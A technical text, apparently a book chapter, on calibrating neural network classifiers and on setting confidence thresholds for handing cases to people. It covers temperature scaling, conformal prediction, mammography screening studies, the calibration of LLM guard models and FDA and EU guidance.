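Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number, the temperature T. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to a calibration test that Cox proposed in 1958. Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling the standard correction for neural networks. The procedure has four steps.

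1. Set aside labelled examples that the network does not train on.
2. Run the trained network on them and store the logits.
3. Find the T that gives the lowest NLL on these examples when it divides all their logits.
4. In use, divide the logits of every new input by this T before applying the softmax.

For the logits 4, 2 and 0, the softmax gives probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at temperature T = 1, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 2. The confidence falls, but dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change their order, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. A temperature below 1 raises confidence, so it can correct an underconfident classifier.

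Step 3 is easy because the NLL is a convex function of 1/T, as Mattei and Loureiro show, with a single minimum if the classifier gets at least one held-out example wrong. At that minimum, the average loss equals the loss expected if the classifier's probabilities were true. For the two-class network of the previous section, with a margin of 6 and an error rate of 5 percent, the best temperature is 2.04, which lowers the confidence from 0.998 to 0.95, equal to the accuracy.

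If the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out examples, the NLL keeps falling as T approaches zero, so minimizing it makes the classifier completely certain. This can easily happen with a small set. A classifier that is right 99 percent of the time has a 13 percent chance of making no mistakes in 200 cases. Mattei and Loureiro suggest not letting T fall below 1. Berta and colleagues, in their work on early stopping, instead mix in a small share of the uniform distribution, 1/(N + 1) for N held-out examples.

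Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, choose the temperature T at which mean confidence equals accuracy on the held-out set, rather than the T that minimises NLL. For a VGG19 network on CIFAR-100, minimising NLL gave T = 2.14 and cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 19.9 points to 5.3, while matching confidence to accuracy gave T = 2.28 and an ECE of 4.8. The two rules' ECEs differed by at most half a point on all eight image classifiers tested, so the choice hardly matters in practice, although the paper's theoretical analysis includes artificial problems where matching confidence to accuracy does clearly better.

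### What one number can and cannot repair

A higher temperature lowers the confidence of every prediction. Mattei and Loureiro prove this, and also prove that a higher temperature raises entropy and most other measures of how spread out the probabilities are. Temperature scaling therefore works well when a classifier is overconfident throughout, but it can't lower some confidences and raise others.

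The three-bin example used earlier to compute ECE shows the limit of temperature scaling. Its bins had confidences of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55, and accuracies of 0.88, 0.72 and 0.60. If the problem has two classes, the best temperature is 1.41, which changes the confidences to 0.89, 0.69 and 0.54. The ECE falls from 5.4 points to 2.8, but the last bin's confidence, which was already too low, moves further from its accuracy.

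Temperature scaling also can't correct for a change in class frequencies. In the clinic example from the previous section, confidence and accuracy were both 80 percent, so the best temperature is exactly 1 and the overstated risks of illness remain. Correcting them requires adding a number to the logit for "ill", which temperature scaling can't do.

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change which of two predictions has the higher confidence. At T = 1, the logits (3, 2, −10) give a confidence of 0.73 and (3, 1, 1) give 0.79. At T = 2, these become 0.62 and 0.58. If the least confident cases are sent to a person, temperature scaling may therefore change which cases are sent, even though it changes no predicted class.

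The guarantee about spread applies to one classification at a time. Language models usually apply the temperature to each word or word fragment separately, and Mattei and Loureiro construct a small example in which raising it makes the whole text less varied. In their example, the higher temperature makes the model more likely to begin with a word that almost fixes the next one.

Why a one-number correction so often suffices is still an open question. Berta and colleagues prove that it removes all calibration error in one case, a linear classifier for two equally common classes whose logits follow bell curves of the same width. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) report in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* that the ideal correction contains a squared term if the widths differ.

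### Corrections with more parameters

Several other methods also work on the outputs of a finished network, but they fit more than one number.

| Method | What it fits | Numbers to fit with 100 classes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One divisor for all logits | 1 | No errors in the held-out set |
| Platt scaling | A multiplier and an offset, for two classes | 2 (two classes only) | Very few examples of one class |
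| Vector scaling | A multiplier and an offset for each class | 200 | Rare classes |
| Matrix scaling | New logits, each a weighted sum of all the old ones plus an offset | 10,100 | More parameters than examples |
| Histogram binning | The observed frequency in each bin, class by class | 1,500 with 15 bins | Nearly empty bins |
| Isotonic regression | A rising step function for each class | Depends on the data | Steps with a probability of zero |

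Platt scaling can correct the probabilities in the clinic example, because its offset can lower the logit for "ill" by 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9. Vector scaling extends this to many classes. Matrix scaling can also correct confusions between particular classes, such as giving "dog" too much probability when the picture shows a wolf.

Histogram binning makes no assumption about the shape of the error, but it needs far more data than temperature scaling. At an accuracy of 80 percent, it takes 1,600 cases to measure a frequency with a standard error of 1 point. Temperature scaling can use the entire held-out set to estimate its one number, while histogram binning with 15 bins needs about 1,600 cases in each bin, or 24,000 in all. Isotonic regression chooses the bin boundaries from the data and never lets the fitted probability fall as the original one rises. If the lowest bin for a class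 contains no examples of that class, every later case in that bin gets a probability of zero for the class, and the NLL becomes infinite if even one of those cases belongs to it.

Guo and colleagues compared these methods on image and text classifiers. The next table gives the ECE, in percentage points and computed with 15 bins, for five of the image networks.

| Network and data | Held-out images | Uncorrected | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Histogram | Isotonic |
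|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 16.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 25.5 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 13.2 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| ResNet-50, 200 bird species | 2,897 | 9.2 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 21.1 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 25,000 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 | failed | 4.4 | 4.8 |

On CIFAR-10 the five corrections are too close to rank. With 100 classes or more, matrix scaling made calibration much worse than no correction, because it had to fit 10,100 parameters to 5,000 images on CIFAR-100. Vector scaling learned nearly the same multiplier for every class, so it had nearly the same effect as temperature scaling. The binning methods also changed some predicted classes, which lowered accuracy.

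These results made temperature scaling the default, but matrix scaling failed partly because its parameters were not constrained. In *Structured Matrix Scaling*, Berta and colleagues apply temperature scaling first, then fit the multipliers, the offsets and the weights between classes with a penalty for departing from it. The penalty rises with the number of parameters and falls as the held-out set grows, so with little data the method stays close to temperature scaling.

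They tested it in 1,365 experiments on 65 tabular datasets with seven kinds of model. On average, the new method lowered NLL by 0.021, compared with 0.015 for a careful implementation of temperature scaling. Unrestrained matrix scaling raised NLL by 0.064. Only the new method beat every other by a statistically significant margin. Temperature scaling was not significantly better than no correction on these datasets.

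The structured method had less of an advantage over temperature scaling on deep image networks. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered NLL by 0.602 and the structured method lowered it by 0.608, whereas unrestrained matrix scaling raised it by 35. The difference was larger for LeNet, where the structured method lowered NLL by 0.273 and temperature scaling by 0.134. Temperature scaling is therefore a strong baseline for deep image classifiers but a weak one for tabular data.

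Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits that never changes a predicted class. Because it preserves accuracy, they recommend it over matrix scaling for very accurate classifiers. Any more flexible correction with the same guarantee has to be nonlinear, such as one in which a small network chooses a temperature for each input.

### Changing the training targets or the loss

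Label smoothing sets the training target to 1 − α + α/K for the true class and α/K for each other class, where K is the number of classes, so that ever larger logits don't keep lowering the training loss. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) compared it with temperature scaling on three tasks.

| Task and network | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, label smoothing |
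|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 15.0 | 2.1 (T = 1.9) | 2.4 (α = 0.05) |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 7.1 | 2.2 (T = 1.4) | 3.5 (α = 0.1) |
| English–German translation, Transformer | 5.6 | 1.8 (T = 1.13) | 1.9 (α = 0.1) |

Label smoothing removed most of the calibration error, but temperature scaling did at least as well on every task without retraining. Müller and colleagues did not tune the smoothing parameter α much on ImageNet, so their results there may overstate temperature scaling's advantage.

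Smoothing also discards information. It pushes the logits of all the wrong classes towards the same value, so the network's output for a picture of a toy poodle no longer shows that it looks more like a miniature poodle than a fish. Müller and colleagues detected the loss through distillation, in which a small "student" network is trained to copy the probabilities of a larger "teacher". On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with ordinary targets and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) had an error rate of 0.67 percent, and its student had 0.74 percent. A teacher trained with smoothing instead of dropout had a lower error rate, 0.59 percent, but its student had a higher one, 0.91 percent. Temperature scaling can't restore the lost information, which matters to anyone who uses the probabilities of the second and third most likely classes.

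Mixup trains the network on blends of two examples. If each pixel of a picture is 70 percent cat and 30 percent dog, the target is 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". Very large logits would increase the loss on such pictures, so the network learns to be less confident on inputs that fall between classes. *On Mixup Training* (2019) reports better calibration with mixup on both images and text. The blended targets act as a kind of label smoothing and have the same weakness, because the proportions of the blend don't depend on how often the network is right.

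Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more certain of the true class:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × log p

Here p is the probability of the true class, and γ sets the strength. At γ = 0, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. At γ = 3, the gradient that raises p is 38 percent as large as under cross-entropy when p is 0.5, but only 0.4 percent as large when p is 0.9. Training therefore does little to enlarge the logits of examples the network already classifies well. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) describes the same effect as a reward for entropy, which keeps the predicted probabilities more spread out.

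In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with either cross-entropy or focal loss. Under cross-entropy, test NLL rose sharply after 150 passes through the data. The rise came entirely from misclassified images, on which the network was growing more confident. Focal loss largely prevented this. The network trained with focal loss had higher accuracy and lower ECE, whether they picked the final network by held-out ECE, NLL or accuracy.

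However, focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. If 90 percent of similar inputs belong to the first of two classes, focal loss with γ = 1 is lowest when the predicted probability of that class is about 0.77. Focal loss can thus make a classifier underconfident when the labels are uncertain, as in many medical tasks.

Weight decay works more directly. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that training cross-entropy reaches its minimum only if the weights grow without limit, and weight decay penalizes that growth. A classifier whose weight decay was tuned for accuracy may still need temperature scaling.

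Much of the benefit of these methods disappears after temperature scaling. Berta and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wang and colleagues, which found that changing the training loss can improve calibration before such a correction but not after it. Roschewitz and colleagues found no training loss reliably better than cross-entropy after correction. But Mukhoti and colleagues got their best results by combining focal loss with temperature scaling, so the question isn't entirely settled. Still, comparing a new loss with an uncorrected softmax network gives little evidence of whether the loss is worth using.

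### When to stop, and when to calibrate

Stopping training early to improve calibration can reduce accuracy, because a network can keep getting better at separating the classes after its calibration has begun to worsen. Mukhoti and colleagues found that stopping cross-entropy training at the lowest held-out ECE improved test ECE but led to a significantly higher error rate.

Berta and colleagues avoid this trade-off by changing the early-stopping rule. After each pass through the data, they fit a temperature on the held-out set and record the NLL after applying it. They keep the network with the lowest corrected NLL, even if its uncorrected probabilities are poor, and apply the temperature at the end.

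They compared this rule with the usual one, which stops at the lowest uncorrected NLL. Both versions had temperature scaling applied at the end, and results were averaged over ten training runs. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, the rule lowered NLL from 0.798 to 0.771 and ECE from 2.0 to 1.6 points, with no real change in accuracy. For an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 94.6 to 95.1 percent and lowered NLL from 0.161 to 0.154, while ECE stayed at about 0.6 or 0.7 points. On house numbers it made almost no difference. The gains are modest but require no extra training. On tabular data, the benefit became clear only with at least about 10,000 examples, 1,600 of them held out.

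### Ensembles

Averaging the predictions of an ensemble's members lowers confidence when the members favour different classes. If one member gives "cat" 0.9 and another gives it 0.3, the average is 0.6. The ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members, but its accuracy is usually higher than theirs. Averaging therefore corrects for overconfidence in the members, but makes an ensemble of calibrated members underconfident.

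The order of averaging and calibration therefore matters. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, tested ensembles of four or eight networks on images, molecular graphs, tabular data and news texts. On CIFAR-10, fitting a separate temperature to each member improved the members' calibration but worsened the ensemble's. One shared temperature, chosen to minimise the NLL of the averaged prediction, improved ECE on three of the four tasks and sometimes worsened it on the graphs. Applying the temperature after averaging works about as well and leaves the ensemble's predicted classes unchanged.

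These results seem to conflict with those of Roschewitz and colleagues, whose best calibrated systems under distribution shift were ensembles with a separate temperature for each member. The likely explanation is that an ensemble's underconfidence counts as calibration error on familiar images but helps offset the drop in accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

When Fredsgaard and Schmidt stopped training according to the NLL of the ensemble instead of that of each member, the networks trained longer and the ensemble made fewer errors. Temperature scaling then added no significant benefit. Choosing the weight decay for the ensemble instead of a single network lowered ECE on CIFAR-10 from 0.9 to 0.6 points. On the tabular task, it raised ECE from 0.1 to 0.4 points but lowered the error rate from 3.31 to 3.16 percent.

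An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much compute to train and run as one. It needs the most compute of the methods here, but it is an appropriate baseline for any new training method that also multiplies compute.

### Held-out data, shift and combined corrections

Every method that fits something after training needs labelled examples that the network could otherwise have learned from, but temperature scaling needs few. In the two-class example with 95 percent accuracy, the corrected confidence equals the accuracy on the held-out set, so its standard error is about 1 percentage point with 500 examples and 0.3 percentage points with 5,000. Fredsgaard and Schmidt usually got the best results by holding out between 1 and 5 percent of the data. The temperature was unstable when they held out less, and the networks performed worse when they held out more because fewer examples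 were left for training.

A temperature is right only for data like the data it was fitted on. Suppose blur lowers the accuracy of the two-class network from 95 to 80 percent. If the blur also halves the margin from 6 to 3, the old temperature of 2.04 gives a confidence of 0.81, which is about right. If the margin falls only to 5, the confidence is 0.92, which is 12 points too high. Temperature scaling therefore works under distribution shift only to the extent that the margins shrink enough to match the drop in accuracy, and on strongly distorted images they usually don't.

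Combining two corrections can undo the benefit of either. In the translation experiment by Müller and colleagues, label smoothing alone left the network well calibrated, and any change of temperature made its calibration worse. The network trained without smoothing also had a lower NLL at every temperature they tried. It is safest to fit the last correction to the output people will use, after any smoothing, averaging or early stopping, and to accept a temperature of 1 if that works best.

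### A minimum set of baselines

A new training method, including the joint energy-based training described later, should be compared with at least the following baselines, all with the same architecture and data augmentation.

1. Ordinary softmax training without correction, to show how large the problem was.
2. The same network with temperature scaling.
3. The same training run, stopped at the lowest NLL after temperature scaling and then corrected.
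4. Label smoothing or mixup, with its strength tuned, both with and without temperature scaling.
5. An ensemble with one temperature fitted to its averaged output, and with about as many members as the new method's cost would pay for.

The comparison should also include structured vector or matrix scaling for tabular data, or wherever the probabilities of all the classes matter. It should show the new method both with and without temperature scaling. If the new method's advantage over the softmax network disappears when both have a fitted temperature, it has improved calibration no more than fitting a single parameter could.

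A fair comparison gives every method the same pool of labelled examples. On CIFAR-10, this could mean 45,000 images for training, 5,000 held out and 10,000 for the final test. Each method may use the held-out images to choose settings, decide when to stop training or fit a correction, but none may use the test images for these purposes. A method that needs no held-out data may train on all 50,000 images, but any held-out images its developers used to choose its settings should count towards its total.

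One can use the same held-out examples to choose when to stop training and to fit the temperature for temperature scaling. Berta and colleagues found that fitting and evaluating the temperature on the same examples worked as well as using separate ones, probably because there is only one number to fit. Methods with many parameters, such as matrix scaling or isotonic regression, need more care. For these, one can fit the correction on four fifths of the held-out set, measure NLL on the remaining fifth, and repeat until each fifth has been used once for evaluation. After choosing the settings, one refits the correction on the whole held-out set.

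Each method should also get the same number of tuning attempts and several training runs with different random starts. Otherwise a carefully tuned new method may beat an untuned baseline.

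## Deciding when a classifier may act without a person

A system that hands uncertain cases to a person needs a confidence threshold at or above which the classifier acts alone. The best threshold depends on how much harm an error does and how much effort a review takes.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Let a human review cost 1 unit and an uncorrected error C units, and suppose for now that the reviewer is always right. If the classifier has a probability p of being right about a case, letting it act alone has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. That is no more than the cost of a review when

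(1 − p) × C ≤ 1, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − 1/C

If an error costs 50 times as much as a review, the threshold is 1 − 1/50 = 0.98.

The rule treats the stated confidence as the true probability. If accuracy among the cases above the threshold is only 0.90, the average loss per case is equivalent to 0.10 × 50 = 5 reviews instead of at most one. Over 1,000 such cases, the expected loss is equivalent to 5,000 reviews, although a person could have checked every case in 1,000.

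Reviewers also make mistakes. If they are wrong in a share h of cases, the expected cost of a review rises to 1 + hC, and the threshold falls to 1 − 1/C − h. A 1 percent error rate would lower it to 0.97. This assumes that reviewers are equally accurate on every case, which is optimistic, because images that confuse a classifier often confuse people too.

Some errors are usually worse than others. Suppose that missing an illness is 200 times as bad as having a person review a case, and a false alarm is 10 times as bad. The classifier should then clear a patient alone only if the probability of illness is at most 0.5 percent, and flag a patient alone only if it is at least 90 percent. A person should review everyone in between. A single limit on the overall error rate would be dangerous. According to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, between 1 and 20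 percent of chest X-rays show disease. If 1 percent do, a program that cleared everyone would miss every illness and still have an error rate of 1 percent.

### Why calibration near the threshold matters most

Average calibration error is a poor guide to whether a threshold is safe. A classifier could give half its predictions a confidence of 0.70, get only 60 percent of those right, and be perfectly calibrated otherwise. Its expected calibration error (ECE) would be 5 points, but if it acted alone only at a confidence of 0.98 or above, the miscalibration would do no harm, because all the affected cases would go to a person.

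Suppose a classifier acts alone when its confidence is at least 0.98, and is perfectly calibrated except on a tenth of its predictions, which have a confidence of 0.985 and an accuracy of 0.90. Its ECE is 0.85 points, but it acts alone on all of those cases, with an expected loss equal to five reviews per case. To act safely without a person, it needs an accuracy of at least 0.98 wherever its confidence is that high. A confidence of 0.999 with an accuracy of 0.985 doesn't change any decision, because both are above the threshold.

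### Checking the threshold directly

The error rate above a threshold can be measured without any calibration score.

1. Fix the threshold.
2. Run the classifier on labelled cases that played no part in training it or choosing the threshold.
3. Keep the cases at or above the threshold and count the errors.
4. Find the highest error rate that would still give so few errors at least 5 percent of the time. This is the 95 percent upper bound.

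With 4 errors in 500 accepted cases, the measured error rate is 0.8 percent and the upper bound is about 1.8 percent, so the classifier meets a limit of 2 percent. With a fifth error, the bound would be 2.1 percent and the classifier would fail. Many good classifiers therefore fail when the sample is small. A classifier with a true error rate of 1 percent would pass about 44 percent of the time with 500 accepted cases and about 98 percent of the time with 2,000.

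Trying several thresholds on the same cases and keeping the best one invalidates the bound, because that threshold may have done well by chance. The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of cases and compute the bound on another. Another remedy is to use a higher confidence level for each bound. With ten candidate thresholds, each bound has to hold with 99.5 percent confidence, and 4 errors in 500 cases then give an upper bound of about 2.5 percent on the error rate.

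### Selective classification and the risk–coverage curve

Selective classification lets a classifier abstain. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) credits the idea to Chow in 1970 and to Geifman and El-Yaniv in 2017. It describes a selective classifier as two functions, one that makes the prediction and one that determines whether to return it, usually by comparing a confidence score with a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases on which the classifier returns a prediction, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold is lowered.

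The next table shows points on such a curve for a hypothetical classifier that makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. The last column counts each automatic error as 50 reviews and adds one review for each case left to a person.

| Coverage | Errors among accepted cases | Selective risk | Total cost in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | – | 1,000 |
| 30% | 0 | 0% | 700 |
| 40% | 1 | 0.25% | 650 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.8% | 700 |
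| 70% | 14 | 2.0% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 60 | 6.7% | 3,100 |
| 100% | 100 | 10% | 5,000 |

At 70 percent coverage the selective risk is exactly 2 percent, and automation saves nothing compared with reviewing every case. Passing the 2 percent test therefore shows only that letting the classifier act alone probably costs no more than full review. The lowest-cost threshold is higher, at the point where the next cases accepted would have an error rate of 2 percent. Raising coverage from 40 to 50 percent saves 100 reviews by accepting 100 more cases, but it adds three errors, which cost as much as 150 reviews. In a real sample, three errors are too few to decide between thresholds this close.

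Papers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the average selective risk over all coverages, so a lower value is better. This average includes coverages that nobody would use, so it helps that *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, also reports the risk at coverages of 50, 70, 80 and 90 percent. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) notes that operators usually fix the highest error rate they can tolerate. They then need to know the coverage at that error rate, which *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) reports for software that identifies molecules. The score also needs enough distinct values. If a language model only ever outputs 90, 95 or 100 percent, there are three possible thresholds, and it may be that none of them meets the limit.

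### Good ranking without calibration, and the reverse

Like discrimination, the risk–coverage curve depends only on the order of the confidences, so a miscalibrated score can still support a good threshold if it ranks predictions well. Cubing every confidence of the classifier in the table would change the value of the threshold that accepts the top 40 percent, but it would still accept the same predictions, and we could find the new value using validation data.

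A calibrated score that is the same for every case, like the base-rate forecaster's, provides no such threshold. If every case scored 0.90, any subset of the 1,000 cases would have an error rate of about 10 percent. Since one error counts as much as 50 reviews, the best policy would be to review every case.

Recalibration rarely improves how well confidence scores rank predictions. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) shows that a correction that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change the gap to an ideal ranking. Temperature scaling can reorder the scores, which sometimes brings small improvements. The paper also cites experiments in which histogram binning and vector scaling consistently made it harder to tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Binning can do this because it gives every case in a bin the same confidence.

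Calibration is still valuable for a score that ranks cases well, because the best threshold can change. If reviews become twice as expensive, or an error would do some patients more harm, a hospital with calibrated probabilities can calculate the new threshold. With an uncalibrated score, it would have to find each new threshold from labelled cases.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of classes instead of one class with a confidence. It guarantees that the set contains the true class with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent.

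1. Take 999 labelled cases that the network did not train on.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability the network gave to its true class.
3. Sort the scores and find the 950th smallest. Suppose it is 0.88.
4. For a new input, include every class whose score would be at most 0.88, meaning every class with a probability of at least 0.12.

A picture with probabilities of 0.66 for "cat", 0.24 for "dog" and 0.10 for "toad" would get the set {cat, dog}. The guarantee holds because the new case's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 95 percent chance of being among the lowest 950. The probabilities don't have to be calibrated for this to hold, but poor ones make the sets larger or less informative.

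The guarantee holds only if future cases are similar enough to the 999 past ones that their order doesn't matter, so it no longer applies under distribution shift.

Demanding more certainty also makes the sets much larger. In *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026) applied a standard method to a 56-layer ResNet on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The sets contained an average of 3.2 classes at 90 percent certainty, 6.9 at 95 percent and 25.8 at 99 percent. Their version of the method also uses the overall size of the logits, which the softmax discards, and it reduced the average at 99 percent to 22.9.

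A natural rule is to let the classifier act alone when the set contains a single class. The error rate on those cases can exceed 5 percent, because the 95 percent guarantee applies to all cases together. If 400 of 1,000 cases get single-class sets, all 50 permitted misses could fall among them, an error rate of 12.5 percent. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) addresses this by using the calibration data to jointly control the share of accepted cases and the risk among them.

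### Evidence from breast cancer screening

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated a handover rule on mammograms from the German screening programme. The data covered about 1.2 million exams from eight sites. The software gave each exam a malignancy score between 0 and 1. Exams below a lower threshold counted as normal, exams above an upper one triggered a warning, and the rest went to a radiologist, who did not see the software's assessment. The team chose both thresholds on validation data by the resulting sensitivity (share of cancers flagged) and specificity (share of normal exams cleared), so the scores only had to rank the exams well.

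The next table gives results for 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two sites that supplied no training data. The results are weighted to match the real frequency of cancer. The percentages in the first column are the software's sensitivity at the lower threshold and its specificity at the upper one, as set on the validation data.

| Who decides | Correctly cleared without a radiologist | Sensitivity | Specificity |
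|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | – | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Software alone | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Both, at 95% and 99% | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| Both, at 97% and 98% | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Both, at 99% and 95% | 44.5% | 93.3% | 91.0% |

The software was worse than a radiologist when it decided every case, but at the 97 and 98 percent setting the combination beat the radiologist on both measures. The study also shows why thresholds need checking at new sites. The team set the threshold for the software alone to match radiologists' sensitivity on the validation data, but at the two new sites the software's sensitivity fell 2.6 points short of theirs.

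These results come from a simulation that assumed radiologists would accept every automatic decision. The data contained only cancers that screening had found, so the study could not test how the software would handle cancers that both of the programme's readers missed. Vara, which develops the software, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

The MASAI trial tested a more cautious arrangement prospectively. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes it as the first randomised trial of AI in a mammography programme. Software sent lower-risk exams to one radiologist and high-risk exams to two. Cancer detection rose and workload fell, while the false-positive rate stayed stable. But a person still read every exam, so the trial didn't test whether software can safely clear patients alone.

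Breast cancer screening has no settled method for choosing thresholds. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) write in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* that it is unclear how to set the score below which software rules out cancer, and they propose a framework based on 114,229 mammograms from one site. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* lists a study whose team chose the cut-off in advance to exclude about half of all exams, which fixed the workload but left the error rate to be measured afterwards.

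### Guard models for language models

Many chatbots rely on a guard model, a classifier that labels a user's prompt or the chatbot's response as safe or unsafe and can block it. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine open guard models on 12 public datasets. These guard models are language models, so the team computed probabilities by applying a softmax to the logits for words such as "safe" and "unsafe".

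WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4 points, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4. In the plotted cases, WildGuard and two versions of Llama Guard made most predictions with confidence above 90 percent, so a threshold in that range would send few cases to a person. On one set of harmful requests, the original Llama Guard had an ECE of 68 points, which is possible only if it was confidently wrong about many of them.

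Calibration was also poor on jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a chatbot's safeguards. WildGuard classified them well, with an F1 score (which combines missed attacks and false alarms) of 92.8 percent, but its ECE was 34.9 points. On chatbots' responses to these prompts, its ECE ranged from 9 to 37 points depending on the chatbot.

Liu and colleagues tried temperature scaling, fitting the temperature on one dataset and applying it to all the datasets. They also tried contextual calibration, which divides the model's probabilities by those it gives to an empty input and needs no labelled data. The table shows average ECE in points for four of the models.

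| Guard model and task | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 |
| Llama Guard 2, prompts | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 |
| MD-Judge, responses | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |
| HarmBench-Mistral, responses | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 |

Neither correction comes close to supporting a threshold such as 0.98. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Even for those, a bound from 500 validation cases, like a conformal guarantee, assumes that future cases resemble past ones, and attackers look for inputs that don't. Anyone setting a guard model's threshold should measure its error rate on fresh attacks as well as on ordinary traffic.

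### How people respond to displayed confidence

Handing a case to a person helps only if that person judges it independently, and displaying the classifier's confidence can weaken that independence. In *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, clinicians overrode 33 percent of AI diagnoses under a framework that scores the quality of each diagnosis, down from 88 percent. They overrode 1.7 percent of diagnoses with a confidence of 90 to 99 percent.

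The study presents this as a gain in trust, but an override rate doesn't show whether the clinician or the classifier was right. Suppose clinicians override 1.7 percent of such diagnoses when only 80 percent of them are correct. Then 20 of every 100 diagnoses are wrong, and clinicians accept at least 18 of those. So overconfidence does damage even when a person formally makes every decision.

Asking people whether they trust a system isn't a reliable check either. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians reported less trust in some forms of AI advice than in a standard clinical rule, but were more likely to agree with the AI. The paper also mentions a small study in which radiologists' trust in an algorithm came mainly from the certainty of its predictions. It is safer to measure how often reviewers catch known errors, both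 when they see the classifier's confidence and when they don't. Hiding the classifier's assessment, as in the German simulation, keeps it from influencing radiologists on the cases it hands over to them.

### What official guidance requires

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, including diagnostic software. Its 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that manufacturers explain how they determined any thresholds and whether they calibrated the model's output. For software that gives a continuous risk score, the draft suggests methods such as calibration plots and decision curve analysis, which weighs missed cases against false alarms over a range of thresholds. It sets no maximum calibration error.

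Other FDA recommendations also apply to the handover rule. The FDA does not generally accept a primary analysis based on point estimates alone, so a result of 4 errors in 500 would need to be reported with its confidence interval. It warns that good overall results may hide poor performance in subgroups, and that repeated measurements of the same patient make intervals too narrow unless the analysis accounts for them. It also describes two hypothetical skin-disease apps that use the same diagnostic model, one of which rejects more images as low quality. That app looks more accurate because it has excluded difficult cases. The FDA advises reporting the share of rejected images and recomputing the results as if the model had got all of them wrong. Comparing selective classifiers without looking at coverage can mislead in the same way.

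None of this is binding. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that the FDA had made finalising the draft a priority for fiscal 2027.

European law is less specific about calibration. According to Recital 74 of the EU AI Act, high-risk systems should have an appropriate level of accuracy, and their instructions should declare the expected performance. Davenport's *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act* quotes the corresponding rule, which requires the instructions to state the level of accuracy, "including its metrics", and any foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Neither passage mentions calibration, so a provider could apparently comply with them by reporting accuracy alone. A hospital that wants to set its own threshold would have to ask the provider for more information.

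### Rare and severe failures

A calibrated classifier can still cause serious harm, because calibration measures how many errors to expect at a given confidence, but not how severe they are or whether they happen together. A classifier that acts alone on 100,000 cases a year with an error rate of 0.8 percent makes 800 errors, and a faulty scanner could cause most of them in one week.

The cost rule can take severity into account if someone knows how common severe errors are. Suppose that 99 percent of errors cost 50 times as much as a review and 1 percent cost 10,000 times as much. The average error then costs about 150 times as much as a review, and the threshold rises from 0.98 to 0.993. In practice, the frequency of the worst errors is the hardest number to obtain. Showing with 95 percent confidence that they occur in fewer than one case in 100,000 would take about 300,000 cases with no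 such error. Where an error could be catastrophic, requiring a person's approval however confident the classifier is makes more sense than looking for a high enough threshold.

The remaining cases need regular audits, because nobody checks the classifier's answers when it acts alone. If it handles 10,000 cases a month, a person can review a random 500 of them. This adds 5 percent of the original workload and measures the error rate again each month on current data.

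## How to train a classifier as a joint energy-based model

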